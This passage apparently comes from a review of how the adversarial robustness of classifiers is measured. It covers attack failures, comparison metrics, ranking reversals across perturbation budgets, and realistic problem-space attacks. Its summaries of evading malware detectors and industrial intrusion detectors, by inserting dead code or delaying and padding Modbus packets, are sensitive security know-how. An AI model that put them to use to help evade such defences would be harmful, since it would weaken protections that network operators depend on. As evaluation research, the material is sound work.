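|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.8% | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
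| Atzmon | 81.3% | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Wang and Zhang's defence looked almost 20 points better than Mądry's in the original papers, but it was 17 points worse under AutoAttack. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, APGD with cross-entropy barely affected Atzmon's network, and FAB had no effect on Xiao's. APGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four on any model.

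Fixed settings can't suit every defence, though. Xiao's method keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, which makes the loss change abruptly between nearby points. Pintor and colleagues wrote an attack for it that averages the loss over 2,000 nearby points. Their attack left robust accuracy at 9%, compared with 18.5% for AutoAttack, but they used only 100 images, so the comparison is rough. They also describe a later tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, which automatically tries different attacks, settings and loss functions on each defence. It outperforms AutoAttack by some margin but needs much more computation.

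### Tests for a failed search

Pintor and colleagues listed six ways in which a gradient-based attack can fail, each with a test and a remedy.

| Problem | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or unavailable | Compute it for a few inputs | Use an approximate derivative for the part of the model that causes the problem |
| The loss changes erratically | Compare the loss at 100 points very close to the input | Average the loss over many nearby points |
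| The attack finds a successful change, then moves away from it | Check every point along the path | Return the best point instead of the last |
| The attack stops too early | Check whether the loss was still improving in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| The change fools a substitute but not the target | Try it on both | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| The attack gets stuck | Remove the limit on the change and see whether the attack still fails | Use a different loss |

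The third problem affected the PGD code in four widely used libraries, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox that Nicolae and colleagues describe. It also affected a test of MalConv, a neural detector of Windows malware. The attack left MalConv with a robust accuracy of 26% on 100 malicious files, but for 12% of the files it had found and then discarded an evasion. Returning the best point it found would have cut robust accuracy to 14% with no extra searching.

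To check for early stopping, Pintor and colleagues record the lowest loss found so far at each step (their attack lowers the loss instead of raising it). They then compute

D = (improvement over the last k steps) / (improvement over the whole run)

with k = 10, and flag the run if D is at least 1%. This test tells an evaluator nothing about a ten-step attack, because the last ten steps are the whole run and D is always 1 if the loss improved at all. The ensemble defence got exactly this value. The evidence that its attack stopped too early is the fall from 48% to zero with more steps.

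Repairing the attacks on seven defences cut robust accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%, with no change in ε. Pintor and colleagues mostly picked defences whose original evaluations other researchers had already shown to be wrong, so these results don't show how common such errors are.

None of the tests found a problem with an attack on Drebin, the linear malware detector, against which even a simple search works well. Robust accuracy was 58% when the attack could add five items to an app and 0% when it could add 25.

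An attack that passes all six tests may still have missed changes that would fool the classifier, and one that fails a test may do so even when no change within the budget would have worked. On six other published defences, attacks with no limit on the change still failed on at least two of ten images, and Pintor and colleagues call those evaluations unreliable. These failures show that the search can get stuck, but it might have got stuck far outside the original budget.

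Some simpler checks need no special software. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends confirming that an attack with many steps outperforms a single-step attack. The evaluator can also plot the loss at each step for one input, and try a smaller step size if the loss often moves the wrong way. With a very large budget, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. The budget needed depends on the data, since people can often still read a handwritten digit after changes of 0.3 to its pixels, but changes of 0.2 make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

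The first of these checks would have exposed a problem with Sabre, a published defence. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Sabre's original evaluation reported higher robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. The same evaluation reported 30% robust accuracy for a rival defence at ε = 0.3, but the actual figure was above 90%.

In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), robust accuracy levelled off as PGD took more steps, from 48.7% after 5 steps to 43.7% after 10, 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200. Further steps would probably have made little difference, but other changes to the attack might have. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven different step sizes, the loss tended to level off below the value that APGD reached.

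### Comparing attacks at equal cost

An attack with ten restarts takes ten times as much computation as the same attack with one, so a comparison between attacks should account for the computation each one uses. AttackBench, a benchmark that Scionis and colleagues describe and build on, allows every attack the same number of queries. Computing the model's output and computing the gradient each count as one query, so with 1,000 queries PGD can take about 500 steps, or 50 steps from each of ten starts.

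AttackBench compares minimum-norm attacks by the curves they produce. For each input, it takes the smallest successful change that any attack in the pool found. The robustness curve from these changes is the attack frontier, the best estimate available from that pool. Let ε_min be the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The area under attack a's own curve up to that budget is

A(a) = ∫ ρₐ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_min

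A stronger attack has a smaller area. The Attack Optimality Index, or AOI, compares this area with the frontier's:

AOI(a) = (ρ(0) · ε_min − A(a)) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − A(frontier))

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy without an attack. An attack that never succeeds below ε_min scores 0, and one that matches the frontier scores 1.

Suppose two attacks find the following smallest changes for four inputs, all of which the model classifies correctly at first.

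| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Area up to 0.4** | **0.25** | **0.275** | **0.225** |
| **AOI** | **0.86** | **0.71** | **1** |

Each area is the average of the column, with values above 0.4 counted as 0.4. For attack A, the index is (0.4 − 0.25)/(0.4 − 0.225), or 0.86. Neither attack reaches 1, because each does better than the other on some inputs.

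In this example, A's poor result on input 4 doesn't lower its index, because the area stops at 0.4. With thousands of inputs, this affects only the hardest few. More seriously, the index depends on which attacks are in the pool. If a third attack found a change of 0.05 for input 1, A's index would fall to 0.80, although A hadn't changed. An AOI close to 1 therefore means that an attack did about as well as the rest of the pool, and all of them may have missed much smaller changes.

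More queries don't always help. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues gave some members of a combined attack only 100 to 200 queries out of a possible 1,000, because running them for longer rarely found smaller perturbations.

### An attack whose settings barely mattered

In *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) varied six search settings of their transfer attack, ETA, one at a time and found little effect. The attacker trains a substitute that combines neural networks with tree models, then picks features that are important to the substitute and easy to exploit. Because the trees have no useful gradient, ETA estimates one from random probes of the substitute and alters the features step by step.

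| Setting | Range tested | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probes per gradient estimate | 10–50 | 92.0–93.5% |
| Size of each probe | 0.01–0.09 | 92.0–93.9% |
| Spread of the random directions | 25–150 | 93.4% throughout |
| Maximum number of steps | 5–30 | 91.0–98.0% |
| Number of important features | 4–12 | 89.9–92.0% |
| Sensitivity threshold for features | 0.01–0.66 | 89.5–90.0% |

In the first two rows, I assume that the original table swapped the symbols for these settings, since it gives 0.05 as the default number of probes.

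Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack is basically insensitive to these settings, which is fair for most of them but not for the maximum number of steps. For that setting, 9.0% of attacks failed at the worst value and 2.0% at the best. They also state that the standard deviation was below 1 point for all four gradient settings (the first four rows), but their table gives 2.85 points for the maximum number of steps.

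The rows are also not quite consistent with each other. When researchers vary one setting at a time, every row should include the result with all settings at their defaults. That result is 93.4% in the third row, but no result in the last row exceeds 90.0%. The tests of the two feature-selection settings probably used different data or a different target.

Varying one setting at a time also can't reveal changes that make an attack fail only when combined. For example, a PGD attack with ε = 0.1 might take 40 steps of 0.01 by default. It can still reach the edge of the budget with ten steps of 0.01 or with 40 steps of 0.0025, so either test would suggest that the setting hardly matters. With both cuts, the attack can move a feature by at most 0.025. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of steps but not the step size, so their test couldn't have found this kind of failure.

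ETA's broader design choices affected its success far more than the six settings did. With a simple neural network as the substitute, ETA fooled XGBoost in only 0.64% of cases on one dataset and 3.40% on another. With the optimised combination of models, success rates ranged from 35% to 100% across the targets. Feature selection raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points on average when the substitute combined several models.

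Because the choice of substitute affects the results, ETA is harder to compare with other attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran two of the rival attacks on a combined substitute, in one case explicitly for fairness, but they ran JSMA on a neural network. On traffic from the Mirai botnet, JSMA fooled the random forest 0% of the time and XGBoost 7%, compared with 63% and 59% for ETA. Much of that gap may come from the substitute, since ETA also did badly against XGBoost when its substitute was only a neural network.

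## Why can one reported result mislead?

Even a perfect attack at a single perturbation budget gives only one point on a robustness curve. The classifier that is most robust at that budget may be less robust than another at a slightly larger or smaller one.

### How two classifiers can swap places

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives a simple example with two classifiers that label every unaltered input correctly. One has a smooth decision boundary, with half the inputs less than ε from it and the other half more than 2ε away. The other has a winding boundary, and every input is between ε and 2ε from it. At a budget of ε, the smooth classifier has a robust accuracy of 50% and the winding one has 100%. At 2ε, the smooth classifier still has 50%, but the winding one has 0%. A researcher could therefore make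 either classifier look much more robust than the other by choosing the budget.

Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two finite sets of positive budgets with no value in common, there are some data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. Their main text doesn't say that the sets must be finite, but the proof relies on it.

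The proof places all the inputs on a number line. Suppose classifier A assigns label 1 to inputs at or above 1, and classifier B assigns it to inputs at or above 2. All inputs whose true label is 0 lie below 1, and all those whose true label is 1 lie above 2, so both classifiers are perfectly accurate before an attack. With a small budget, an attacker can fool A only by moving a label-0 input up past 1, and B only by moving a label-1 input down past 2. The two robustness curves therefore depend on different inputs, so we can shape each curve separately.

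For example, put four 0s at 0.65, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.85, and three 1s at 2.05, 2.25 and 2.25.

| Budget (ε) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs A still gets right | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Inputs B still gets right | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

A leads at 0.1 and 0.3, and B leads at 0.2 and 0.4. Adding inputs at other distances would produce more swaps.

In this example the attacker alters inputs with both labels, whereas attacks on a detector usually alter only malicious inputs. If the attacker alters only malicious inputs and two detectors apply different thresholds to the same number, the one with the lower threshold is always at least as robust, so their ranking can't reverse. The ranking can reverse if the detectors use different features, because a malicious flow may be far above one detector's threshold and only just above the other's.

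### Crossings in real classifiers

The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not that they are common. Risse and colleagues therefore also compared small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The table lists the networks' robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ limit, calculated from their error rates.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
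| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins for two norms at once | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. It is last by only one point, but the network trained with a robust loss goes from 5 points behind it to 19 points ahead as the budget grows. All three budgets are within the range that CIFAR-10 papers normally use. Risse and colleagues ran PGD with a library's default settings, so a better search for adversarial examples might change some of these figures.

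*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* had reported a similar reversal in 2019, in a comparison of 16 image classifiers under 15 attacks. Under white-box attacks, a classifier trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, was more accurate than an ordinary adversarially trained network at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Two common summary measures did not show this reversal, because TRADES led on both. Its accuracy under BIM at ε = 8/255 (about 0.03) was 56.8%, compared with 48.3% for the other network, and the median size of the smallest successful change was 0.037, compared with 0.030.

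That reversal matters less than the ones Risse and colleagues found, because 0.15 is almost five times the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

Training can also produce a robustness curve that looks best at the reported budget. If a training method moves the decision boundary until every input is 0.101 away, robust accuracy is 100% at ε = 0.1 and zero at 0.11. Risse and colleagues saw what may be a mild version of this on two sets of small greyscale images, where the slope of the curve changed at about 0.1, the training budget.

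Testing at one budget has been common. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 adversarial robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for a single budget, five for a handful, and only five for a wide range. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) still keeps ε at a library's default of 8/255 for all its budgeted attacks, and describes a sweep over ε as the most informative robustness check it omits.

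### Thirty defences under four norms

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a much larger comparison, covering 20 defences for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet. They tested each defence with minimum-norm attacks on 1,000 images, under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

The researchers chose which attacks to run from a pool of seven, including versions with random restarts and versions that aim for a particular wrong label. One was a new form of APGD that shrinks its budget after each success and expands it after each failure. Starting with no attacks selected, the researchers repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack would most improve the combined result per added query, as measured by the average Attack Optimality Index on 17 of the defences. They saved the combination at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and tested all three versions on the other 13 defences.

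The table shows the number of those 13 defences on which the new 12,000-query combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the reference budget | Average robust accuracy at the reference budget, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

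The whole-curve comparison probably favours the new combination. AutoAttack gives only one point per run, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. They also scored both methods against the best results from their own pool of attacks. At the reference budget, where the comparison is more direct, the new combination did clearly better under ℓ2, cutting one ImageNet model's robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. It was slightly weaker under ℓ∞, the most studied norm, although AutoAttack used at most about 6,700 queries per image on these models.

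Each larger combination contains the smaller ones, so extra queries can only lower the measured curve. Scionis and colleagues suggest using this to reject weak defences early. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, testing can stop because the new defence will do worse in the 12,000-query test. The new defence may still be more robust, since both curves are only upper bounds on robustness. The attacks in the pool also all rely on gradients, so they could badly overestimate the robustness of a defence that hides its gradients.

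### How much the rankings move

Scionis and colleagues ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten perturbation budgets (ε). Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places as ε varied. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places.

A figure caption in the same paper seems to contradict this. It describes the ImageNet models I1 and I3 as the only ℓ∞ case in which two curves cross beyond the reference budget. The discrepancy is partly explained by the range of budgets. The reported rank changes also cover budgets below the reference of 4/255, although the paper's introduction describes them as happening beyond it, so many of them could have happened at smaller budgets.

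Even so, more than one pair must change order beyond the reference budget. At 4/255, I3 has a robust accuracy of 54.1% and I1 has 45.3%, and four other models fall between them. If I1 later overtakes I3, each of those four must either drop below I1 or rise above I3, so at least four more pairs change order. The caption's count may include only pairs that had never swapped before the reference budget, which would leave out some of these.

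A change in rank can also reflect a trivial difference. At the reference budget, I3 leads the next model by 0.1 points, or one image in 1,000. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a different sample of images could easily reverse their order. Small differences are especially likely to change ranks where the curves are close together, such as at large budgets, where most models are near zero.

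### Does the area under the curve solve the problem?

An obvious response is to summarise the whole curve by the area under it. The result then depends on where the area stops. Consider two invented classifiers:

| Budget (ε) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of A | 95% | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Robust accuracy of B | 85% | 80% | 70% | 50% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives these areas, in percentage points times ε:

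- Up to 0.1, A has 4.625 + 3.75 ≈ 8.4 and B has 4.125 + 3.75 ≈ 7.9.
- Up to 0.2, A has 8.375 + 3.5 ≈ 11.9 and B has 7.875 + 6 ≈ 13.9.

A has the larger area under the accuracy curve when the cut-off is a budget of 0.1, but B has the larger area when it is 0.2, and the order changes at about 0.133. Ranking by area can also differ from ranking by accuracy at the cut-off. A has the larger area up to 0.1, although B is 10 points more accurate at that budget.

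Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, adjust the area for differences in accuracy at the start of the range. If f(ε) is the accuracy at budget ε, their score over the range from ε₀ to ε₁ is

R = (area under f from ε₀ to ε₁) / (f(ε₀) · (ε₁ − ε₀))

A classifier that loses no accuracy over the range scores 1. With ε₀ = 0 and ε₁ = 0.1, A scores 0.88 and B scores 0.93, so the adjustment reverses their ranking by area. If the range stops at 0.05, A is very slightly ahead again. Kunhardt and colleagues describe the range as an experimental choice. The adjustment helps when comparing datasets of different difficulty, but a classifier that is right only 40% of the time at every budget would get a perfect score.

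Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off with their Defense Optimality Index, or DOI. For each input x, let d(x; f) be the smallest successful change that the attacks find against defence f, and let d*(x) be the largest of these values across all the defences. The curve drawn from the values of d* is the defence frontier. It describes an imaginary model that is as robust on each input as the best real defence. The index is

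DOI(f) = (area under the curve of f) / (area under the defence frontier)

Both areas run up to the budget where the frontier reaches zero. Every defence's curve has reached zero by then too, so each area is simply an average distance:

DOI(f) = (average of d(x; f)) / (average of d*(x))

The smooth and winding classifiers can have the same average despite different robust accuracy. Suppose half the inputs are 0.05 from the smooth boundary and the other half are 0.25 from it, while every input is 0.15 from the winding one. Both classifiers have an average distance of 0.15. The frontier distance is 0.15 for the first half and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.20. Both classifiers therefore have a DOI of 0.75, even though their robust accuracy differs by 50 points at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2.

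The DOI and robust accuracy at the reference budget also rank real defences differently. I3 has the highest robust accuracy of the ImageNet models at 4/255, but only the fourth-highest ℓ∞ DOI. On CIFAR-10, defence C6 is third in robust accuracy at 8/255 but has the highest DOI. Both rankings are valid, but the DOI counts robustness at any budget, including ones too large to matter in practice. Raising one input's distance from 0.05 to 0.25 adds as much to the DOI as raising ten inputs' distances from 0.03 to 0.05.

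The score also depends on which defences are in the comparison. If a third defence had a distance of 0.25 on every input, the frontier's average would rise to 0.25 and the other two classifiers' scores would fall to 0.60, although neither classifier had changed. Their order would stay the same, because every score has the same denominator.

Scionis and colleagues produced eight DOI rankings, one for each combination of norm and dataset, and six of them were identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. This suggests that the rankings don't depend much on the number of queries, but it doesn't suggest that one average is an adequate summary. The researchers advise anyone choosing between two defences to consider which part of the curve matters for their use.

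### One score for each norm

The DOI still requires a choice of norm. The table shows where four of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences rank under each one.

| Type of change used in training | Rank under ℓ0 | Rank under ℓ1 | Rank under ℓ2 | Rank under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1st | 18th | 18th | 18th |
| ℓ1 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd | 16th |
| ℓ2 | 5th | 2nd | 1st | 12th |
| ℓ∞ | 13th | 14th | 16th | 1st |

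Each of these defences is best against the type of change it was trained on. A leaderboard for ℓ∞ alone would put the last one at the top without showing that it ranks in the bottom half under every other norm.

Changing the norm can change which classifier ranks as more robust, even for the simplest classifiers. Göpfert and colleagues proved that, for a weighted sum, switching between the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms only stretches or compresses the robustness curve, but by an amount that depends on the classifier's weights. Suppose the margin of the uneven detector from earlier is raised from 1.2 to 1.44. It is then more robust than the even detector in the ℓ∞ norm, where evading it takes a change of 0.144 compared with 0.12, but less robust in the ℓ2 norm, where it takes 0.30 compared with 0.34.

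### The case for a fixed budget

A shared reference budget still has advantages. *RobustBench* uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 for ImageNet. These shared limits let its organisers compare more than 120 results on the same terms, and they ran the standard evaluation independently of the people who submitted the models. Testing one budget also takes much less computation than testing ten if each needs a separate run. A required value also prevents researchers from picking the one that makes their own defence look best.

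The organisers took these values from earlier research, which chose them so that the correct label should stay the same after any permitted change. They describe robustness to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient. A low score is therefore informative on its own, because if an attack leaves a robust accuracy of 5% at 8/255, the true figure can't be higher than 5% at any larger budget under the same norm. A high score at 8/255 doesn't guarantee a high score at larger budgets.

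A single value may also be enough when the threat is well understood. If something outside the classifier reliably prevents changes larger than ε, robustness beyond ε doesn't matter.

The reference has to suit the models, though. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares two measures of robustness on a large collection of image classifiers. Switching to AutoAttack cut the average score from 0.2 to 0.04, so most models scored close to zero and were hard to tell apart. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.64, and the order of the models changed substantially. A smaller perturbation budget could separate the models near zero, while a larger one might be better for comparing the few that did well.

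The perturbation budget also has to suit the data. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images with different labels, using pixel values from 0 to 1. It was 0.88 for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. A budget of 0.3 is therefore plausible for the digits, but it would let an attacker turn some traffic signs into different ones. Even 0.035 is too much for the closest pair of signs, because the image halfway between them is within that budget of both. A classifier can give that image only one label, so an attack can succeed on at least one of the two originals.

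### What a single figure needs

A reader can interpret a single result only if the report also gives:

- **The measure and the inputs.** This includes the number of inputs, whether errors made before the attack count, the result without an attack, and a detector's false-positive rate.
- **The full budget.** This means ε with its norm and feature scale, the features the attack could change, and whether any percentage is the permitted maximum or the share actually changed.
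- **The attacker's knowledge.** In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, a defence that adds random noise inside the network had a robust accuracy of 79.7% at 8/255 against NES, an attack that sees only the model's output probabilities. Against BIM, which uses the model's gradients, it had 23.5%.
- **The search settings.** The power-system random forest flagged 56% or 95% of attacked points depending on θ and γ. A good result under a short search may not last, either. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compares PGD with 10 and 200 steps on 42 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. The share of inputs that survived 10 steps had almost no correlation (−0.006) with how much further that share fell at 200.
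- **The reason for the budget.** It matters whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results, and whether they trained the defence at the same value.

Most of this information fits into a sentence or two. For example, the classifier C6 correctly classified 66.7% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under a white-box attack with 12,000 queries per image that could change every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Images that C6 misclassified before the attack count as errors, and 8/255 is the standard perturbation limit for this dataset.

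## Which settings correspond to an attack someone could carry out?

A setting corresponds to a real attack only if someone could produce the altered input, the input would still do what the attacker wants, and its correct label would stay the same. Many of the perturbation budgets in a typical sweep fail at least one of these tests, so researchers have to choose the sweep's range partly from facts about computer networks, software or human readers.

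### Numbers that describe nothing

In *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, Merzouk (2024) ran seven attacks on simple neural detectors for three sets of network traffic. One attack set a packet's time to live to 474, although the field can't exceed 255. Another gave a connection a duration of −22 seconds. Merzouk counted how many altered flows had values outside the range seen in the test data, values other than 0 or 1 in a yes-or-no feature, or two mutually exclusive categories at once, such as the protocols TCP and UDP.

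| Attack | Out-of-range value | Invalid yes-or-no value | Two categories at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM, DeepFool | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | 99–100% | 100% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ∞ | 74–99% | 75–100% | 0–49% |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ0 | 0–70% | 15–100% | 0% |
| Saliency-map attack | 0–7% | 1–68% | 1–68% |

The ranges cover the three datasets. Merzouk deliberately ran the attacks without clipping, so ordinary clipping and rounding would remove many of these errors. The errors also don't explain why the attacks worked. On CIDDS-001, the saliency-map attack cut detection from 99.5% to 0.5% by changing about two of 35 features, yet fewer than 2% of the flows it altered had any of the three errors.

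Clipping can't make a flow's features consistent with each other. In *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022) therefore distinguish limits on a single feature from limits that depend on other features. They also distinguish what the domain permits from what a particular kind of attack requires. For example, a flow with one login attempt is valid traffic but useless for guessing passwords. Their method records combinations of values seen in each class and alters a flow by switching to another recorded combination. This prevents mismatches such as a service that doesn't run over the chosen protocol, although a combination seen in old traffic won't necessarily suit a new attack.

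### Changing the object itself

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* uses the term "feature space" for the lists of numbers that a classifier receives, and "problem space" for the apps, files or packets behind them. An attack in the problem space has to respect four kinds of limit:

- **Available transformations:** what the attacker can add, remove or edit. For instance, an attacker may be able to add code to an app but not safely remove any.
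- **Preserved semantics:** what the object must still do, which the attacker checks with a set of tests.
- **Plausibility:** whether the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the change survives steps such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

Let φ(z) be the features of an object z, and suppose the attacker wants to change them by δ. A real transformation T usually gives

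φ(T(z)) = φ(z) + δ + η

where η stands for side-effect features, the changes that come along because the object has to remain valid. For example, adding a call to an Android function may also require the attacker to add its parameters and the code it depends on. These extra features can help the attacker or make the object look more malicious.

The researchers tested their attack on Drebin, a linear malware detector, and on Sec-SVM, its hardened version. The attack copies pieces of working code from benign apps into a malicious one. The copied code never runs because it is guarded by a condition that is always false, though an analysis tool would find that hard to recognise. The attack rejects any piece that would add more than one permission or a permission that Android lists as dangerous.

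The attack evaded both detectors with every app that the tool managed to build, but this success rate leaves out apps on which the code-analysis software crashed. The attacker also had complete knowledge of the detector. Inserting the code took under 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes. The researchers confirmed that the altered apps installed and started, but didn't test every function.

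The researchers conclude that counting changed features overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness. In the earlier comparison, evading Sec-SVM took fifteen changed features, while evading the other detector took two. But one piece of copied code can add many features, so an attacker doesn't need a separate edit for each. The altered apps also had similar statistics, such as size, whichever detector they were built to evade.

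### One action, several features

Network flows have the same kind of links. Suppose an attacker sends five packets of 60 bytes, one per second. The table shows what happens if the attacker delays the last packet by two seconds, adds 40 bytes to every packet, or does both.

| Feature | Original | Delay | Padding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (seconds) | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Mean gap (seconds) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
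| Longest gap (seconds) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Packets per second | 1.25 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Total bytes | 300 | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| Mean packet size (bytes) | 60 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Bytes per second | 75 | 50 | 125 | 83 |

The delay changes five of the seven features and the padding changes three. With the number of packets fixed, lengthening the flow always raises the mean gap by the same proportion and lowers the packet rate. If the duration grows by 50%, for example, the packet rate falls by a third. A budget that allows a large ε but only one changed feature therefore can't describe this delay.

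The number of changed features also depends on which packets the attacker alters. Delaying only the fourth packet by half a second would change the longest gap and no other feature in the table. In this example, the attacker directly controls only the length of the delay, the number of added bytes and which packets to alter. These choices determine the share of features that change and how much each one changes.

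Delay and padding can partly cancel out when an attacker combines them. Delay alone lowers the rate from 75 to 50 bytes per second and padding alone raises it to 125, but both together bring it to 83.

### Delays and padding on an industrial network

In 2026, Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues tested these two actions on recorded packets (*Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations*). Modbus TCP is a protocol that control computers use to read and set values on industrial equipment. Its traffic is very regular because the computers repeatedly request the same readings from the same devices.

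The recordings came from a simulated electrical substation. The attacker controlled one of three machines: a device outside the industrial network, an operator's control station that sends requests, or a field device that sends responses. The attacker knew that a trained classifier was monitoring the network but couldn't see its features, parameters or output.

Galli and colleagues trained a decision tree, a random forest and a gradient-boosting model for each position. They tried five alterations:

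- delay each malicious packet by a random part of the time until the next packet
- delay it by almost all of that time (the "static" delay)
- add zero bytes to a random half of the malicious packets
- add zero bytes to all of them
- combine the static delay with padding on every packet

They kept the packets in order, stayed within the protocol's maximum message size and updated the length fields. They recalculated the flow features from the altered packets, so linked features changed together. Across the three models, three positions and five alterations, the detection rate fell below 50% in 31 of 45 cases. The table gives the random forest's detection rates. The reported precision implies a false-positive rate below 1% in each position.

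| Alteration | External device | Control station | Field device |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| Random delay | 100.0% | 24.7% | 16.3% |
| Static delay | 99.9% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| Padding, half the packets | 41.0% | 70.2% | 36.8% |
| Padding, all packets | 0.0% | 78.6% | 3.4% |
| Static delay and padding | 0.0% | 82.3% | 27.3% |

The attacker's position determines which action works. Delays barely affect detection of the external device but work very well from inside the network. Galli and colleagues suggest that traffic from outside already has irregular timing, so the detectors had learned not to depend on timing. Padding, by contrast, has only a modest effect on the random forest at the control station.

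More padding doesn't always lower detection. Padding all the packets instead of half lowered detection for the external device and the field device, but raised it slightly at the control station for all three models. Combining delay and padding was less effective than either static action alone in five of the nine pairings of model and position, and less effective than the delay alone in a sixth.

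Galli and colleagues suggest that the combined changes resemble the normal variability of legitimate traffic. That can't be the whole explanation, because malicious flows that resemble legitimate ones should be harder to detect. The changes may also partly cancel each other out, as with bytes per second in the invented flow, but nobody has tested this. An attacker who can make both changes could still use only the delay, but the experiment always applied both. An attacker who can't see the detector's output may not know which option to choose.

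The experiment compares kinds of action more than amounts. Galli and colleagues didn't vary the maximum delay or the number of added bytes, which they leave to future work. The random and static delays come closest to a comparison of amounts, since a random delay is about half as long on average. At the field device, the longer static delay cut the random forest's detection rate from 16.3% to 1.2%.

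The padding may also be less realistic. In a Modbus request that writes several values, the byte count has to match the number of values. A strict device could therefore reject a padded request unless the attacker also raised the number of values, which would make the device write extra zeros. Galli and colleagues edited recorded traffic, so no device had to accept the altered messages. The delays are a safer basis for judging the threat, if the malicious commands still work when they arrive late.

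### Text that still means the same

Researchers often limit how many words an attack on text can replace, but this doesn't ensure that the text keeps its meaning. Replacing one word can turn a positive review into a negative one, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two well-known attacks that replace words with near-synonyms. Both choose replacements using embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that related words are close together. But related words don't always mean the same thing, and opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" can be close because they appear in similar sentences.

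People who compared the original and altered texts often judged that the meaning had changed. The attacks also introduced grammatical errors in 38% of cases. Morris and colleagues used the human ratings to set stricter limits and added a grammar check. The new limits required a similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement, and at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. With these changes, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

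Most of the original success therefore depended on changes that the stricter rules prohibit. Other kinds of rewording could still fool the classifiers, because the attacks could only swap single words, while a person could rewrite the whole sentence. The strict rules may also reject some texts that would work for an attacker. A spammer can tolerate bad grammar if readers still understand the offer, though someone submitting a machine-written essay probably can't.

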